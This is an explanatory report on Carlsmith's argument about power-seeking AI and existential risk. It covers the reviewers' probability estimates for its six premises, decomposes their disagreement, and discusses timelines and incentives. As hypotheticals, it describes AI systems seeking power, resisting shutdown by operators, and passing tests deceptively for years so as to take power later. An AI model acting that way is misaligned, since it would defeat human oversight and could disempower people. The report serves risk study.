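# Outside reviewers' probabilities for Joe Carlsmith's six-premise argument on power-seeking AI

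## The six-premise argument and how outside estimates were collected

An existential catastrophe, following the philosopher Toby Ord's definition, is an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to human civilization. This includes human extinction and outcomes in which people survive with almost no say over what happens next. One long-standing worry is that artificial intelligence could cause such a catastrophe by seeking power. In this scenario, people build highly capable systems that end up with objectives their designers did not intend. Because power helps with nearly any objective, the systems take it from humans and keep it.

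In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Joe Carlsmith (2021) used six premises to argue that power-seeking AI could cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He put a probability on each premise, and together these gave about a 5% chance of such a catastrophe. Carlsmith was then a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that funds work on AI risk among other causes. Open Philanthropy asked a number of people to review the draft and supply their own probabilities. Twelve of those reviews are public, and their overall estimates run from 0.00002% to above 77%, a range of more than six orders of magnitude.

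### Two definitions

The argument concerns what Carlsmith calls APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware) systems. Advanced capability means that a system outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering, military strategy, hacking or persuasion. Agentic planning means that it makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, using models of the world. Strategic awareness means that those models represent, with reasonable accuracy, what would follow from gaining or keeping power over people.

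An automated chief executive would be an APS system if it planned a company's long-term strategy better than any human could and understood the world well enough to predict what would happen if it had more computing power or if the staff tried to switch it off. It would qualify even if engineers assembled it from several modules, none of which would qualify alone. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human players at Go, plans but is not an APS system, because its models cover only the board.

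The threshold for an APS system is lower than for "human-level AI" or superintelligence. Carlsmith chose to err on the side of including weaker systems, some of which might not threaten anyone, so a high probability that APS systems will be feasible is a weaker forecast than it may sound. He also defined "advanced" relative to the world of 2021. A system could meet that definition in a future where everyone's defences have improved and its skills no longer give it much power.

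Carlsmith's second definition is of misaligned behaviour, which is behaviour that designers did not intend and that is caused by the system's objectives. A trading program that loses money because it misjudged a share price is incompetent, but its objectives may be fine. His example of misalignment is a system that runs an electrical grid for two towns and, because of a flaw in its objectives, sends electricity only to town A during certain storms. People in town B could suffer badly, but the system has not tried to gain or keep power. If it broke into other computers to get better at supplying town A, or resisted the operators' attempts to take it off the grid, that would be misaligned power-seeking, which Carlsmith shortens to "PS".

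A system is practically PS-misaligned if it would seek power in this way on some input it actually receives once deployed. If the grid system would resist its operators only during a kind of storm that never occurs, it is practically PS-aligned, though still worrying. Carlsmith also defines a stricter standard, full PS-alignment, for systems that would not seek power this way on any physically possible input, but his premises use the practical one. Developers can therefore meet the standard partly by controlling where a system operates and what it can do, without perfecting its objectives.

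### The six premises

The short names below come from the questionnaire Open Philanthropy later sent to reviewers, with minor changes in capitalization. Every premise has the same deadline, 2070, and each one after the first is conditional on all the earlier ones being true.

1. Timelines: it becomes possible and financially feasible to build APS systems.
2. Incentives: there are strong incentives to build them.
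3. Alignment Difficulty: APS systems that would be practically PS-aligned if deployed are much harder to develop than APS systems that would be practically PS-misaligned but look attractive enough to deploy anyway.
4. High-Impact Failures: some deployed APS systems meet inputs on which they seek power in misaligned ways, and together they do more than $1 trillion of damage, in 2021 dollars.
5. Disempowerment: some of this power-seeking grows, in aggregate, to the point of "permanently disempowering ~all of humanity".
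6. Catastrophe: that disempowerment is an existential catastrophe.

The Timelines premise requires only that people could build the systems at an affordable cost. Carlsmith uses "incentives" broadly in the Incentives premise. In his example, if people will pay for tables and flammable wood is the only or cheapest material, there are incentives to make flammable tables, even if buyers would prefer fireproof ones. So the premise can hold even if nobody particularly wants a machine with strategic awareness, if such machines are the efficient way to get some job done.

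The Alignment Difficulty premise is that safe APS systems will be harder to build than unsafe ones that people would still want to deploy. Someone who thinks safe APS systems will be very hard to build can still reject the premise if they expect the unsafe ones to look so unsafe that nobody will want to deploy them.

Carlsmith compares the trillion-dollar threshold with the costs of two disasters. It is roughly six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, which was about $160 billion in 2021 dollars, and far below the $16 trillion that the economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated as the cost of Covid-19 to the United States. The premise counts damage collectively, so the damage may come from many separate systems.

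The tilde in the fifth premise means "roughly", and "in aggregate" means that no single system has to take over the world. The meaning of "disempowerment" is less definite. Ben Garfinkel, one of the reviewers, told Carlsmith that he had trouble telling which outcomes qualified beyond the obvious ones, in which AI systems kill or imprison people. Carlsmith replied that those were close to the typical cases he had in mind, and that he would add worlds in which humans lack the resources or opportunities to pursue their ends. He conceded that a takeover through voluntary trade, if most people would not have wanted it on reflection, is a borderline case. Two reviewers could therefore agree on how likely every event is and still give different probabilities for Disempowerment.

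Carlsmith chose 2070 partly for rhetorical reasons, since he and many of his readers, or their children, can expect to live to see whether the claims come true. Most of the reasoning does not depend on the date, but the probabilities do. A reviewer who thinks APS systems will be very dangerous but does not expect them until 2090 will report a low probability.

### Carlsmith's own figures

The probability of a premise on the assumption that all earlier premises are true is its conditional probability. To give one for High-Impact Failures, a person has to imagine a world that already contains feasible APS systems, strong incentives to build them, and a serious gap between the difficulty of safe ones and the difficulty of tempting unsafe ones. The question is then how often such a world also sees a trillion dollars of damage. The chain rule of probability makes it legitimate to multiply the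 answers. For two claims,

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A),

and the same step repeats for each further premise. The premises need not be independent of one another. Any dependence should already be in the conditional figures, if the person giving them has managed to update properly on what came before.

| Premise | Carlsmith's conditional probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 65% |
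| Incentives | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment Difficulty | 40% | 20.8% |
| High-Impact Failures | 65% | 13.5% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The last column shows a chance of between 13% and 14% of reaching trillion-dollar failures along this route, but Carlsmith thought humanity would probably contain them. Dividing the final product by the 65% for Timelines gives about 8%, which is his implied risk by 2070 if APS systems become feasible by then.

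Carlsmith treated 5% as a lower bound because power-seeking AI could cause a catastrophe even if one of the premises were false. For instance, someone might build an APS system out of scientific curiosity without any strong incentive, or a system that falls short of the APS definition might seek power anyway. He would add "maybe" a percentage point or two for such cases, though he called even that adjustment unprincipled. This is one reason a person's overall estimate, the probability they state for the catastrophe itself, need not equal the product of their six answers.

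When Carlsmith put low-end and high-end values into all six premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and on which considerations he had in mind. The six conditional probabilities must average about 86% (geometric mean) to give 40% and about 46% to give 1%. Carlsmith's own probabilities average 61%. A reviewer can therefore reach a very different estimate from his without holding an extreme opinion on any single premise. Carlsmith also tried rewording the argument with fewer premises to check whether the number of steps was lowering the result.

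In May 2022, Carlsmith added a note to the report saying that his estimate had risen to above 10%, without specifying which premises' probabilities he had changed. Raising Alignment Difficulty alone from 40% to 80% would give 10.3%, and smaller increases across several premises could also bring the estimate above 10%. "Above 10%" has no upper bound, so it is less informative than the original figure. In March 2023, in *Shorter version of report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Carlsmith (2023) announced an edition less than half as long for the Oxford University Press volume *Essays on Longtermism*. The long report still gives the May 2022 figure and no newer one.

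### The questionnaire

Open Philanthropy collected the outside estimates with a standard form, *Alignment report reviewer questions*, which asked reviewers to read the report, answer the questions and email the document back to an Open Philanthropy address under the name Nick. This was very likely Nick Beckstead, whom Carlsmith thanks for guiding the investigation. By default Carlsmith would see the answers so that he could improve the next version, but reviewers could send private remarks separately. The form ended by asking for permission to publish the answers, and then to attach the reviewer's name.

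The form opened with general questions about whether the project made sense, how the reviewer would summarise the argument, and whether the argument was clear and convincing. It then went through the report part by part. Each part began with a short summary of Carlsmith's reasoning, followed by a request for objections. Most parts ended with the question "What rough probability would you place on the following claim?" and the premise. From Incentives onward, the questions listed the earlier premises to assume, so reviewers had to keep five in mind when they reached Catastrophe.

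Open Philanthropy described the task as assigning rough probabilities to "imprecisely operationalized claims". It said that short answers were fine and asked only for a loose sense of where the reviewer stood. It suggested choosing between bets as one way to define a probability. For example, someone who thinks Kanye West is less than 10% likely to be the next president would rather bet on one face of a ten-sided die than on his election, with a $10,000 prize either way. This gives a figure such as 30% a meaning, but it can't make the claim being assessed more precise. Small differences between reviewers therefore deserve very little weight, but a hundredfold difference deserves more.

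After the last premise, the form listed Carlsmith's own six probabilities, their product of about 5%, and his sensitivity range. The form gives the low end of that range as about 0.1%, ten times lower than in Carlsmith's report, so one of the two figures is presumably a mistake or left over from a draft. The form asked for the reviewer's overall probability, "from scenarios where all of 1-6 are true", only after showing these numbers. If that question is taken literally, the only consistent answer is the product of the reviewer's own six probabilities, which excludes catastrophes that happen in other ways.

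This order makes anchoring more likely, the tendency to settle near a number one has just seen. Reviewers were exposed to the figures even earlier, because they were instructed to read the report first and it contains them. Aschenbrenner's answers in *Alignment report reviewer questions* (2021) show how this worked. On Timelines, he wrote that the report's 65% seemed too high and gave 25%. On Incentives, his whole answer was that Carlsmith gives 80% and that this seemed right to him. Garfinkel also gave 80% on Incentives.

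Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who summarised the report for the Alignment Newsletter, provides a partial check on anchoring. He filled in his own numbers without looking at Carlsmith's and got 3%, which he then revised to about 4% because he thought he had been too low on High-Impact Failures. This is close to Carlsmith's 5%, which suggests that people could reach a similar answer without seeing his figures. But Shah is only one person, and he had commented on the project at an earlier stage. In any case, anchoring would pull the reviewers toward Carlsmith and so toward each other. It cannot explain why their estimates were so far apart, and their true disagreement may be wider than the published estimates show.

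### The reviewers

Carlsmith (2021) published the first ten of the twelve reviews on 16 December 2021 in *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, with his replies written into them. He added Eli Lifland's review in October 2022 and Ben Levinstein's in July 2023. In October 2023 he attached the results of a separate project with superforecasters, people whom the company Good Judgment had selected for their forecasting record. An academic economist who works on AI also wrote a review but declined to make it public in that format.

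Four of the twelve were academic philosophers. Levinstein taught at the University of Illinois, and David Wallace, best known for his work on the philosophy of physics, taught at the University of Pittsburgh. Christian Tarsney and David Thorstad were at the Global Priorities Institute in Oxford when they wrote their reviews. After moving to Vanderbilt University, Thorstad wrote *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), which criticises formal attempts to prove that artificial agents will tend to seek power.

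Another four worked on risks from AI or were starting to. Garfinkel studied AI governance in Oxford. Daniel Kokotajlo was a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a group concerned with large-scale suffering from future technology, and Neel Nanda was a mathematics graduate starting a career in AI alignment. Nate Soares ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which had been warning about misaligned AI for longer than almost anyone else. Instead of keeping to the form, he set out his disagreements in an essay, *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, and his answers do not correspond neatly to all six premises.

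Lifland was a forecaster. Leopold Aschenbrenner had just finished a degree in economics and mathematics at Columbia University and described himself as "less steeped in the AI debate". Carlsmith lists the two anonymous reviewers only as a software engineer on an AI research team and an academic computer scientist.

The reviews are not a sample of expert opinion, and averaging their probabilities would mean little. Carlsmith says only that they came from "various sources", without giving a rule for who was invited, and the published set includes only reviewers who consented to publication. A third of the reviewers are philosophers, and few are machine-learning researchers, whose work the first premise is about. Carlsmith also thanks two of the twelve, Garfinkel and Soares, for input at earlier stages of the project. He worried about selection in his own case too, noting that the people he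 talks to most about these questions are heavily selected for being concerned about them.

The group is better suited to the narrower purpose of showing where careful readers disagree about the argument. Everyone in it engaged with the argument at length, and most gave probabilities for the same claims, so their answers can show which steps they disagree on. Their written comments often show why. A survey asking several hundred specialists a single question about extinction could not show where they disagree with the argument or why. The answers do reflect when they were given, though. Aschenbrenner described his as his views from about July 2021, and the first ten reviews were all public almost a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

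## The reviewers' numbers and which premises separate them

The table below lists the twelve people's answers from Carlsmith's summary of the reviews, from the highest overall estimate to the lowest, with Carlsmith's own at the end. It also includes the product of each person's six conditional probabilities. The products, averages and percentage shares that follow are this report's own calculations unless credited to someone else. A dash means there is no figure, and an asterisk marks a figure that needs explanation.

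| Reviewer | Timelines | Incentives | Alignment Difficulty | High-Impact Failures | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Product | Overall estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soares | 85% | — | 95%* | — | — | — | 77%* | >77% |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 44% | 65% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% | 30% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 11% | 12% |
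| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9.0% | 9% |
| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| Anonymous 1 | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2.3% | 2% |
| Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | — | 1.7%* | 2% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Anonymous 2 | >99%* | 50% | — | >80% | far below 1% | far below 0.1%* | — | <0.001% |
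| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% | 0.00002% |
| Carlsmith | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5.1% | 5% |

Soares has dashes because he answered a three-step version of the argument. His 95% under Alignment Difficulty assumes only that Timelines is true, and a second 95% covers everything from deployment to catastrophe. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* he multiplied the three figures to get 77% but added that they seemed a bit too low, so the 77% is a lower bound.

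Wallace gave no probability for the Catastrophe premise. His other five answers multiply to 1.7%, so any Catastrophe probability above about 88% would give a product that rounds to the 2% he stated.

Anonymous 2's answers are the hardest to interpret. The Timelines answer could mean "above 99%" or "above 0.99%", and Carlsmith suspects that the reviewer misread the Catastrophe premise. The reviewer gave no figure for Alignment Difficulty, but the other answers, taken literally, put the product below 0.0005% whatever that figure would be. If the reviewer would have agreed with Carlsmith's 95% on Catastrophe, the upper bound rises to nearly 0.5%, about a thousand times higher. This possible misunderstanding therefore affects the product more than most of the real disagreements in the table do.

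The other nine people answered all six questions. For eight of them, the overall estimate matches the product of their six answers, apart from rounding. Kokotajlo's differs because he distrusts the multiplication. Garfinkel reported his product as his overall estimate but was a little surprised by it, and wrote afterwards that he would have predicted something closer to a couple of percent.

Wallace and Anonymous 1 both reached an overall probability of 2%, but they disagree strongly about the premises. Wallace thinks APS systems will probably not be feasible by 2070, but if they are and the next two premises hold, he is almost sure they will cause a trillion dollars of damage. Anonymous 1 is 90% confident that the systems will be feasible and, on the same conditions, only 10% confident of the damage. If Wallace changed only his Timelines estimate to Carlsmith's 65%, his overall probability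 would rise to 11%, and the same change to Anonymous 1's estimate for High-Impact Failures would raise theirs to 15%. Both results are well above Carlsmith's own overall probability.

### Three averages

The median of the twelve overall estimates is about 2.8%, halfway between the 2% and the 3.5% in the middle of the list. The arithmetic mean is about 17%. The geometric mean, which is the twelfth root of all twelve estimates multiplied together, is about 1%. (All three treat the two bounds, above 77% and below 0.001%, as if they were exact.)

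The median, arithmetic mean and geometric mean differ so much because each responds to a different part of the list. Kokotajlo's and Soares's estimates make up 71% of the sum behind the arithmetic mean, while the four lowest estimates add almost nothing to it. The geometric mean depends on ratios, so a tiny estimate can pull it down as much as a large one can pull it up. Without Thorstad's and Anonymous 2's estimates, it would be 5.8%. If Anonymous 2's estimate were a hundred times smaller, the median and arithmetic mean would stay practically the same, but the geometric mean would fall by about a third.

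In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, a forecasting-contest essay, Bates warned that "means are misleading" when conditional probabilities are uncertain across several orders of magnitude. His best estimate of the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI was about 1.6%, but he preferred to present the whole distribution, in which a risk below 3% is more likely than not. Half of the twelve reviewers also gave probabilities below 3%. Their arithmetic mean, 17%, would still be the right number for someone who had to place a bet and thought each reviewer equally likely to have the right probability, but there is little reason to think that of this group.

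*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, a 2023 article, turned Carlsmith's argument into an interactive model and entered the reviewers' answers, which produced a fourth figure, a median of 9.15%. This is not comparable with 2.8% because it was calculated from the reviewers' answers to the premises rather than their overall estimates, and because the model returned no result for some reviewers who resisted dividing the argument into six steps.

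Even so, 9.15% is puzzling, since the median of the nine complete products in the table is only 3.5%. One possible explanation is that the medians were taken before multiplying. Multiplying the median answers on the six premises (65%, 80%, 65%, 63%, 50% and 90%) gives 9.6%. The median usually comes from a different reviewer from one premise to the next, and none of the nine gave all six of these answers.

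### Dividing one disagreement among the premises

Kokotajlo's product is 44% and Garfinkel's is 0.4%, so Kokotajlo's is about 108 times as large. He gave a higher answer on every premise. To see how much each premise contributes, it helps to write the ratio of the products as a product of six ratios:

Kokotajlo's product / Garfinkel's product = 2.57 × 1.13 × 5.00 × 1.80 × 3.17 × 1.31 ≈ 108.

Logarithms make it possible to give each premise's ratio a percentage share of the total, because they turn multiplication into addition: log(a × b) = log a + log b. In base 10, a ratio of 10 has a logarithm of 1, and a ratio of 100 has a logarithm of 2. The six premises' ratios multiply to 108, so their logarithms add up to the logarithm of 108, which is a little over 2.

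| Premise | Kokotajlo | Garfinkel | Ratio | Logarithm of the ratio | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 77% | 30% | 2.57 | 0.409 | 20% |
| Incentives | 90% | 80% | 1.13 | 0.051 | 3% |
| Alignment Difficulty | 75% | 15% | 5.00 | 0.699 | 34% |
| High-Impact Failures | 90% | 50% | 1.80 | 0.255 | 13% |
| Disempowerment | 95% | 30% | 3.17 | 0.501 | 25% |
| Catastrophe | 98% | 75% | 1.31 | 0.116 | 6% |
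| All six | 44% | 0.4% | 108 | 2.032 | 100% |

(The rounded figures do not add up exactly.) Alignment Difficulty is the largest item, and together with Disempowerment it makes up 59% of the gap. If Kokotajlo persuaded Garfinkel only on Alignment Difficulty, Garfinkel's product would rise from 0.4% to 2%. Persuading him on Disempowerment as well would bring it to 6%, and adding Timelines would bring it to 16%. The order of persuasion does not affect a premise's share of the gap, because each premise multiplies the product by a fixed factor.

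### Dividing the spread of the whole group

The same idea works for more than two people. Let L be the logarithm of a person's product, and let l₁ to l₆ be the logarithms of their six answers, so that L = l₁ + ... + l₆. The variance of L, its average squared distance from the group's mean, measures how far apart the products are on the logarithmic scale. It divides exactly into six parts:

Var(L) = Cov(l₁, L) + ... + Cov(l₆, L).

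Cov stands for covariance, which measures how much two quantities rise and fall together. A premise's share is its covariance with L, divided by Var(L). The share is large when reviewers' answers to that premise vary widely and the low answers come from reviewers with low products. It can be small or negative when the low answers come from reviewers whose products are high because of their answers to other premises.

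This calculation can use only the nine complete sets of answers. The table shows the result with and without Thorstad because his product is so far from the others.

| Premise | Eight reviewers, without Thorstad | Nine reviewers, with Thorstad |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 20% | 1% |
| Incentives | 2% | 9% |
| Alignment Difficulty | 25% | 48% |
| High-Impact Failures | 17% | 6% |
| Disempowerment | 25% | 36% |
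| Catastrophe | 11% | 0% |

No premise accounts for much more than a quarter of the spread among the eight reviewers. The Incentives premise hardly matters, and the other five all matter. This is partly because reviewers who are pessimistic about one premise tend to be pessimistic about the rest. If their answers to different premises were unrelated, but varied as much on each premise as they do now, the variance of L would be about half as large.

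Catastrophe shows the effect most clearly. The eight answers range from 50% to 98%, which is modest compared with the other premises, but Aschenbrenner gave the lowest answer and also has one of the two lowest products. Most of Catastrophe's 11% share comes from this tendency for answers to move with those on the other premises. High-Impact Failures' share, by contrast, depends heavily on Anonymous 1, who is optimistic on that premise but pessimistic on Alignment Difficulty and Disempowerment.

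*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* fitted a probability distribution to the reviewers' answers on each question. Under those distributions, about 10% of experts would put the risk above 17%, whereas three of the twelve reviewers did. A model that draws each answer separately ignores the correlation between one person's answers, so it produces too few people who are pessimistic on every question. That may explain the gap, although twelve reviewers are too few to be sure the gap is real.

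Adding Thorstad makes the variance more than six times as large, so the second column mostly reflects how he differs from the other eight reviewers. The main differences are his 0.1% on Alignment Difficulty and his 0.5% on Disempowerment. His 75% on Timelines is higher than most, but his product is the lowest of all, so his Timelines answer offsets the other eight reviewers' contribution to that premise's share.

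There is no reason to think Thorstad's answers were slips. They multiply to the overall estimate he gave, and *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) still disputes the claim that agents with many different goals would have reason to seek power, at least in the strong form he thinks the argument needs. But nobody can easily tell by introspection whether they hold a probability of 0.1% or 1%, and on a logarithmic scale that difference is as large as the one between 10% and 100%.

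### How much weight the shares can bear

With only eight people, one person's answers can change the results a lot. Without Garfinkel, the share of Alignment Difficulty falls from 25% to 12%. Without Anonymous 1, the share of High-Impact Failures falls from 17% to 11%, and without Aschenbrenner, the share of Disempowerment falls from 25% to 18%. But the share of Incentives stays below 5% whichever person is left out.

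The calculation leaves out Wallace, whose 10% is the lowest clear answer on Timelines, only because he skipped Catastrophe. If we fill that gap with Carlsmith's 95% and add Wallace to the eight, Timelines rises to 27%, slightly ahead of Alignment Difficulty at 26% and Disempowerment at 23%. So the ranking of those three premises means very little. The calculation also leaves out Soares, the most pessimistic of the twelve, because including him would require inventing a way to split his last 95%.

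The spread is also partly a result of who was invited. Two more economists who doubted the Incentives premise, for example, would have changed the column of shares. In a comment below the reviews, Carlsmith explained that Open Philanthropy approached a few people because it expected them to have well-developed views that disagreed with the report in one direction or the other. It chose a few more to learn how generally thoughtful people with different backgrounds would react, and others came through a note to the Global Priorities Institute or miscellaneous routes. He added that the reactions of machine-learning researchers in particular had not been the priority.

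On the logarithmic scale, the gap of 13 or 14 percentage points between Lifland's product and Kokotajlo's is small, because the ratio is less than 1.5. The 11-point gap between Levinstein's and Thorstad's is much larger, because the ratio is about 500,000. Someone deciding how much to spend on preventing a catastrophe might reasonably care about the two gaps almost equally, so the ordinary scale is also worth checking. A rough way to do this is to start from Carlsmith's six figures, replace one at a time with the lowest and then the highest answer among the eight reviewers, and see how far his 5.1% moves.

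| Premise | Lowest and highest answer | Carlsmith's product with each |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 25% and 90% | 2.0% and 7.1% |
| Incentives | 50% and 90% | 3.2% and 5.8% |
| Alignment Difficulty | 15% and 80% | 1.9% and 10.3% |
| High-Impact Failures | 10% and 90% | 0.8% and 7.1% |
| Disempowerment | 20% and 95% | 2.6% and 12.2% |
| Catastrophe | 50% and 98% | 2.7% and 5.3% |

Measured in percentage points, Disempowerment and Alignment Difficulty again move the result most, by about ten and eight points, and Incentives and Catastrophe move it least. Including Thorstad's answers would lower the bottom of the range for Disempowerment and Alignment Difficulty to nearly zero, but would widen each range by only two or three points. Thorstad's estimate is a tiny fraction of Carlsmith's, but it can be at most 5.1 points lower, because Carlsmith's own estimate was 5.1%.

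## Timelines and Incentives: whether such systems will be feasible and wanted

The first two premises are that APS systems will be feasible by 2070 and that people will have strong incentives to build them. Probabilities for Timelines range from Wallace's 10% to Anonymous 2's "above 99%", if that is what the reviewer meant. Probabilities for Incentives are closer together, with every reviewer who gave one except Thorstad choosing between 50% and 90%.

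### What Carlsmith's 65% rested on

Carlsmith spent little of his report on Timelines and relied mostly on forecasts others had made by April 2021. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 model for Open Philanthropy starts from estimates about the human brain and extrapolates trends in machine learning. It put the probability of "transformative AI" by 2070, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, at more than 65%. Forecasters on the public site Metaculus had a median date of 2038 for the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system with human-level ability across most tasks. In a 2017 survey, AI experts gave a median probability of more than 30% or more than 50%, depending on the wording, to machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2066, but only 3% or 10% to the full automation of labour by then. Carlsmith found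 the experts' answers inconsistent and gave the exact numbers little weight.

None of these forecasts was about APS systems specifically. Carlsmith could imagine going somewhat below 65% but thought a figure under about 10% would be "weirdly confident". Wallace's answer is at that limit.

Of the AI systems of the time, Carlsmith thought AlphaGo and its successors AlphaZero and MuZero met his definition of agentic planning, and that various self-driving cars probably did too. He was unsure about AlphaStar, which plays the strategy game StarCraft, because a program can carry out a long strategy without representing where it leads. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, could write a business plan, but this would count as agentic planning only if the model chose its words to bring about some outcome. He did not think self-driving cars had strategic awareness, because their models of the world,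 like AlphaGo's, covered too little of it.

### Reasons for low answers on Timelines

Aschenbrenner's 25% depended on his impression that long-range planning is much harder than human-level language modelling. He told Open Philanthropy that this made APS systems substantially less likely by 2070 than very powerful or human-level AI in general. He was thinking of a system that passes extensive tests, behaves well for years after release and coordinates with similar systems, all so that it can take power later. Carlsmith agreed that human-level language models would not necessarily plan this well, but said he was already forecasting something more advanced.

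They may also have been forecasting different things. A system could be strategically aware in Carlsmith's sense without being able to sustain a deception for ten years. Aschenbrenner found the line between agentic planning and strategic awareness fuzzy, so his 25% may be for a more capable system than the premise requires.

Garfinkel gave no explanation for his 30%, but his comments to Open Philanthropy on the definition of APS systems suggest one. Individuals don't usually carry out tasks like engineering alone. Thousands of people and many pieces of software have worked on the International Space Station. When Garfinkel tried to imagine "an AI system" that fully automates such work, he pictured a large collection of distinct parts, and he suggested defining APS systems to exclude a loose network of thousands of models. That would make Timelines harder to satisfy. Carlsmith hesitated because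 he didn't want readers to conclude that modular AI has none of the problems in his report, but he agreed that the abstraction of "an AI system" could mislead. He wrote that Google is an agent in some sense, but that anyone who predicted its behaviour as if it were one very big human would often be wrong.

Wallace also expected longer timelines than Carlsmith did. He suspected that learning to build APS systems at all is closely connected with learning how AI goals and motivations work. If so, people would need to solve a harder scientific problem before they could build these systems, but by then they would also know more about controlling them. This would help explain why Wallace gave low probabilities for both Timelines and Alignment Difficulty.

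### Reasons for high answers on Timelines

Soares gave six reasons for his 85% in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, most of them about how the field looked to him. He thought AI had changed so much since 1970 that the remaining distance to AGI was plausibly shorter than the distance already covered. Fifteen years earlier, people had said AGI was far off because computers couldn't recognise images, play Go or write simple programs, and computers had since learned to do nearly everything on that list. Anecdotes about the Wright brothers and Enrico Fermi suggested to him that the world looks like this when a technology is close, although he admitted that it can look similar when the technology is a little further off. He therefore saw no grounds to be shocked if some group reached the brink of AGI in two years, or in twenty.

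His other two reasons were more technical. He considered Cotra's estimates conservative, because a machine might need less computing power than a brain and because fifty years leaves a lot of room for new ideas. He also came to expect a lot of progress when he adjusted his expectations so that progress would exceed them about as often as it fell short.

Carlsmith was sympathetic but replied with the example of brain emulation, which means copying a human brain in software. After more than fifty years of impressive neuroscience, researchers may still have done less than half the work. He also questioned the significance of experts no longer being able to name specific obstacles to AGI. Engineers can list the obstacles to very fast interstellar spacecraft because they understand roughly what such a craft would need. With AI, he thought, people might not recognise an obstacle if there was one.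 Soares answered that researchers confidently named obstacles until about 2014 and then became nervous about doing so. He conceded that he had exaggerated a little, since he still expected some kinds of theorem proving to come only just before AGI.

Soares gives good reasons not to be confident that AGI is far away. They are weaker support for 85% in particular, because someone who thinks AGI could come at almost any time might also say 60%. He was also forecasting his own concept, systems capable of long and deep chains of thought, instead of APS systems. Carlsmith considered this a demanding standard and said he was open to betting against 85% on it once he had worked out his own view better.

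Kokotajlo put the median date at 2030. In the comments below Carlsmith's collection of reviews, he argued mainly from the computing power used to train AI. He had earlier described what researchers could do with the ideas of 2020 and a trillion times (twelve orders of magnitude) more computing power. Bigger models had kept improving predictably and gaining new abilities, such as learning a task from a few examples, and he expected both trends to continue. He denied that the same method would have produced false alarms in earlier decades, because before 2010 there were no such trends to extrapolate and forecasters would have expected computing power for AI to grow by one or two orders of magnitude per decade, not five or six.

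Kokotajlo then argued that anyone who assigns an 80% probability to those twelve orders of magnitude being enough should assign at least 40% to six being enough, since otherwise they would be claiming to know rather precisely where the threshold lies. Carlsmith came to accept something close to this, but he gave only 65% to twelve, so he could give 25% to six. His probability of APS systems by 2030 was therefore about 20%, compared with Kokotajlo's 50%. Both expected language models to keep improving with scale for at least the next few orders of magnitude, but they disagreed about whether a system with human-level text prediction and superhuman exam scores would be anywhere near an APS system. Carlsmith cited a DeepMind paper on the language model Gopher, which found that scale helped less with mathematics and logical reasoning, but he noted that other results were also relevant.

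Their questionnaire answers understate this disagreement. They were 30 percentage points apart on 2030 but only 12 apart on 2070, for which Kokotajlo gave 77% and Carlsmith 65%. Kokotajlo said the difference between 20% and 50% hardly mattered for decisions. Carlsmith thought it could well matter, especially to someone who believes the risk is much higher if the systems arrive soon.

### Why anyone would build them

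On Incentives, Carlsmith assumed that people will want to automate work such as research and strategy. He was less sure that they would need APS systems to do it. Translating languages and classifying proteins don't seem to require agentic planning or strategic awareness, and specialised systems may need less of both. Developers might also avoid building APS systems because of the danger, or out of moral concern for the systems themselves. He still gave the premise a probability of 80%, for three reasons.

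The first and most important was usefulness. Planning helps most in new and complicated environments with few chances for trial and error, such as launching a product, running an experiment or fighting a war. Even a system that only answers questions might benefit from planning which data to gather and which lines of reasoning to follow. But Carlsmith was wary of his own argument, because people have often predicted that AI would need a certain ability for a task because humans use it, and he thought those predictions had a poor record. The self-driving cars of 2021, for example, had little of the broad understanding of their surroundings that one might have expected them to need.

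A company could also get the benefits of planning by combining programs that don't plan individually. In Carlsmith's automated chief executive, one program proposes business strategies, another predicts their effect on long-term earnings, a third predicts whether a panel of people would consider the strategies legal and ethical, and a fourth divides the chosen strategy into tasks. A human could do one of these jobs as a check, but the company would be under pressure to automate it if the human slowed the process down.

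His second reason concerned the available techniques. For most useful tasks, there may be too little data to train a separate system. The cheapest approach could be to train one general planner with broad knowledge of the world and then adapt it to each job, even if some jobs need no planning. Developers who train models on huge amounts of internet text would also find it hard to prevent them from learning about their own strategic situation.

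The third ground, byproducts of sophistication, covers planning that nobody intended. Training a system to predict text might cause it to plan, perhaps in ways its developers couldn't detect. A system might also infer strategically important facts from harmless-looking information, or several simple systems might behave like an agent when they interact.

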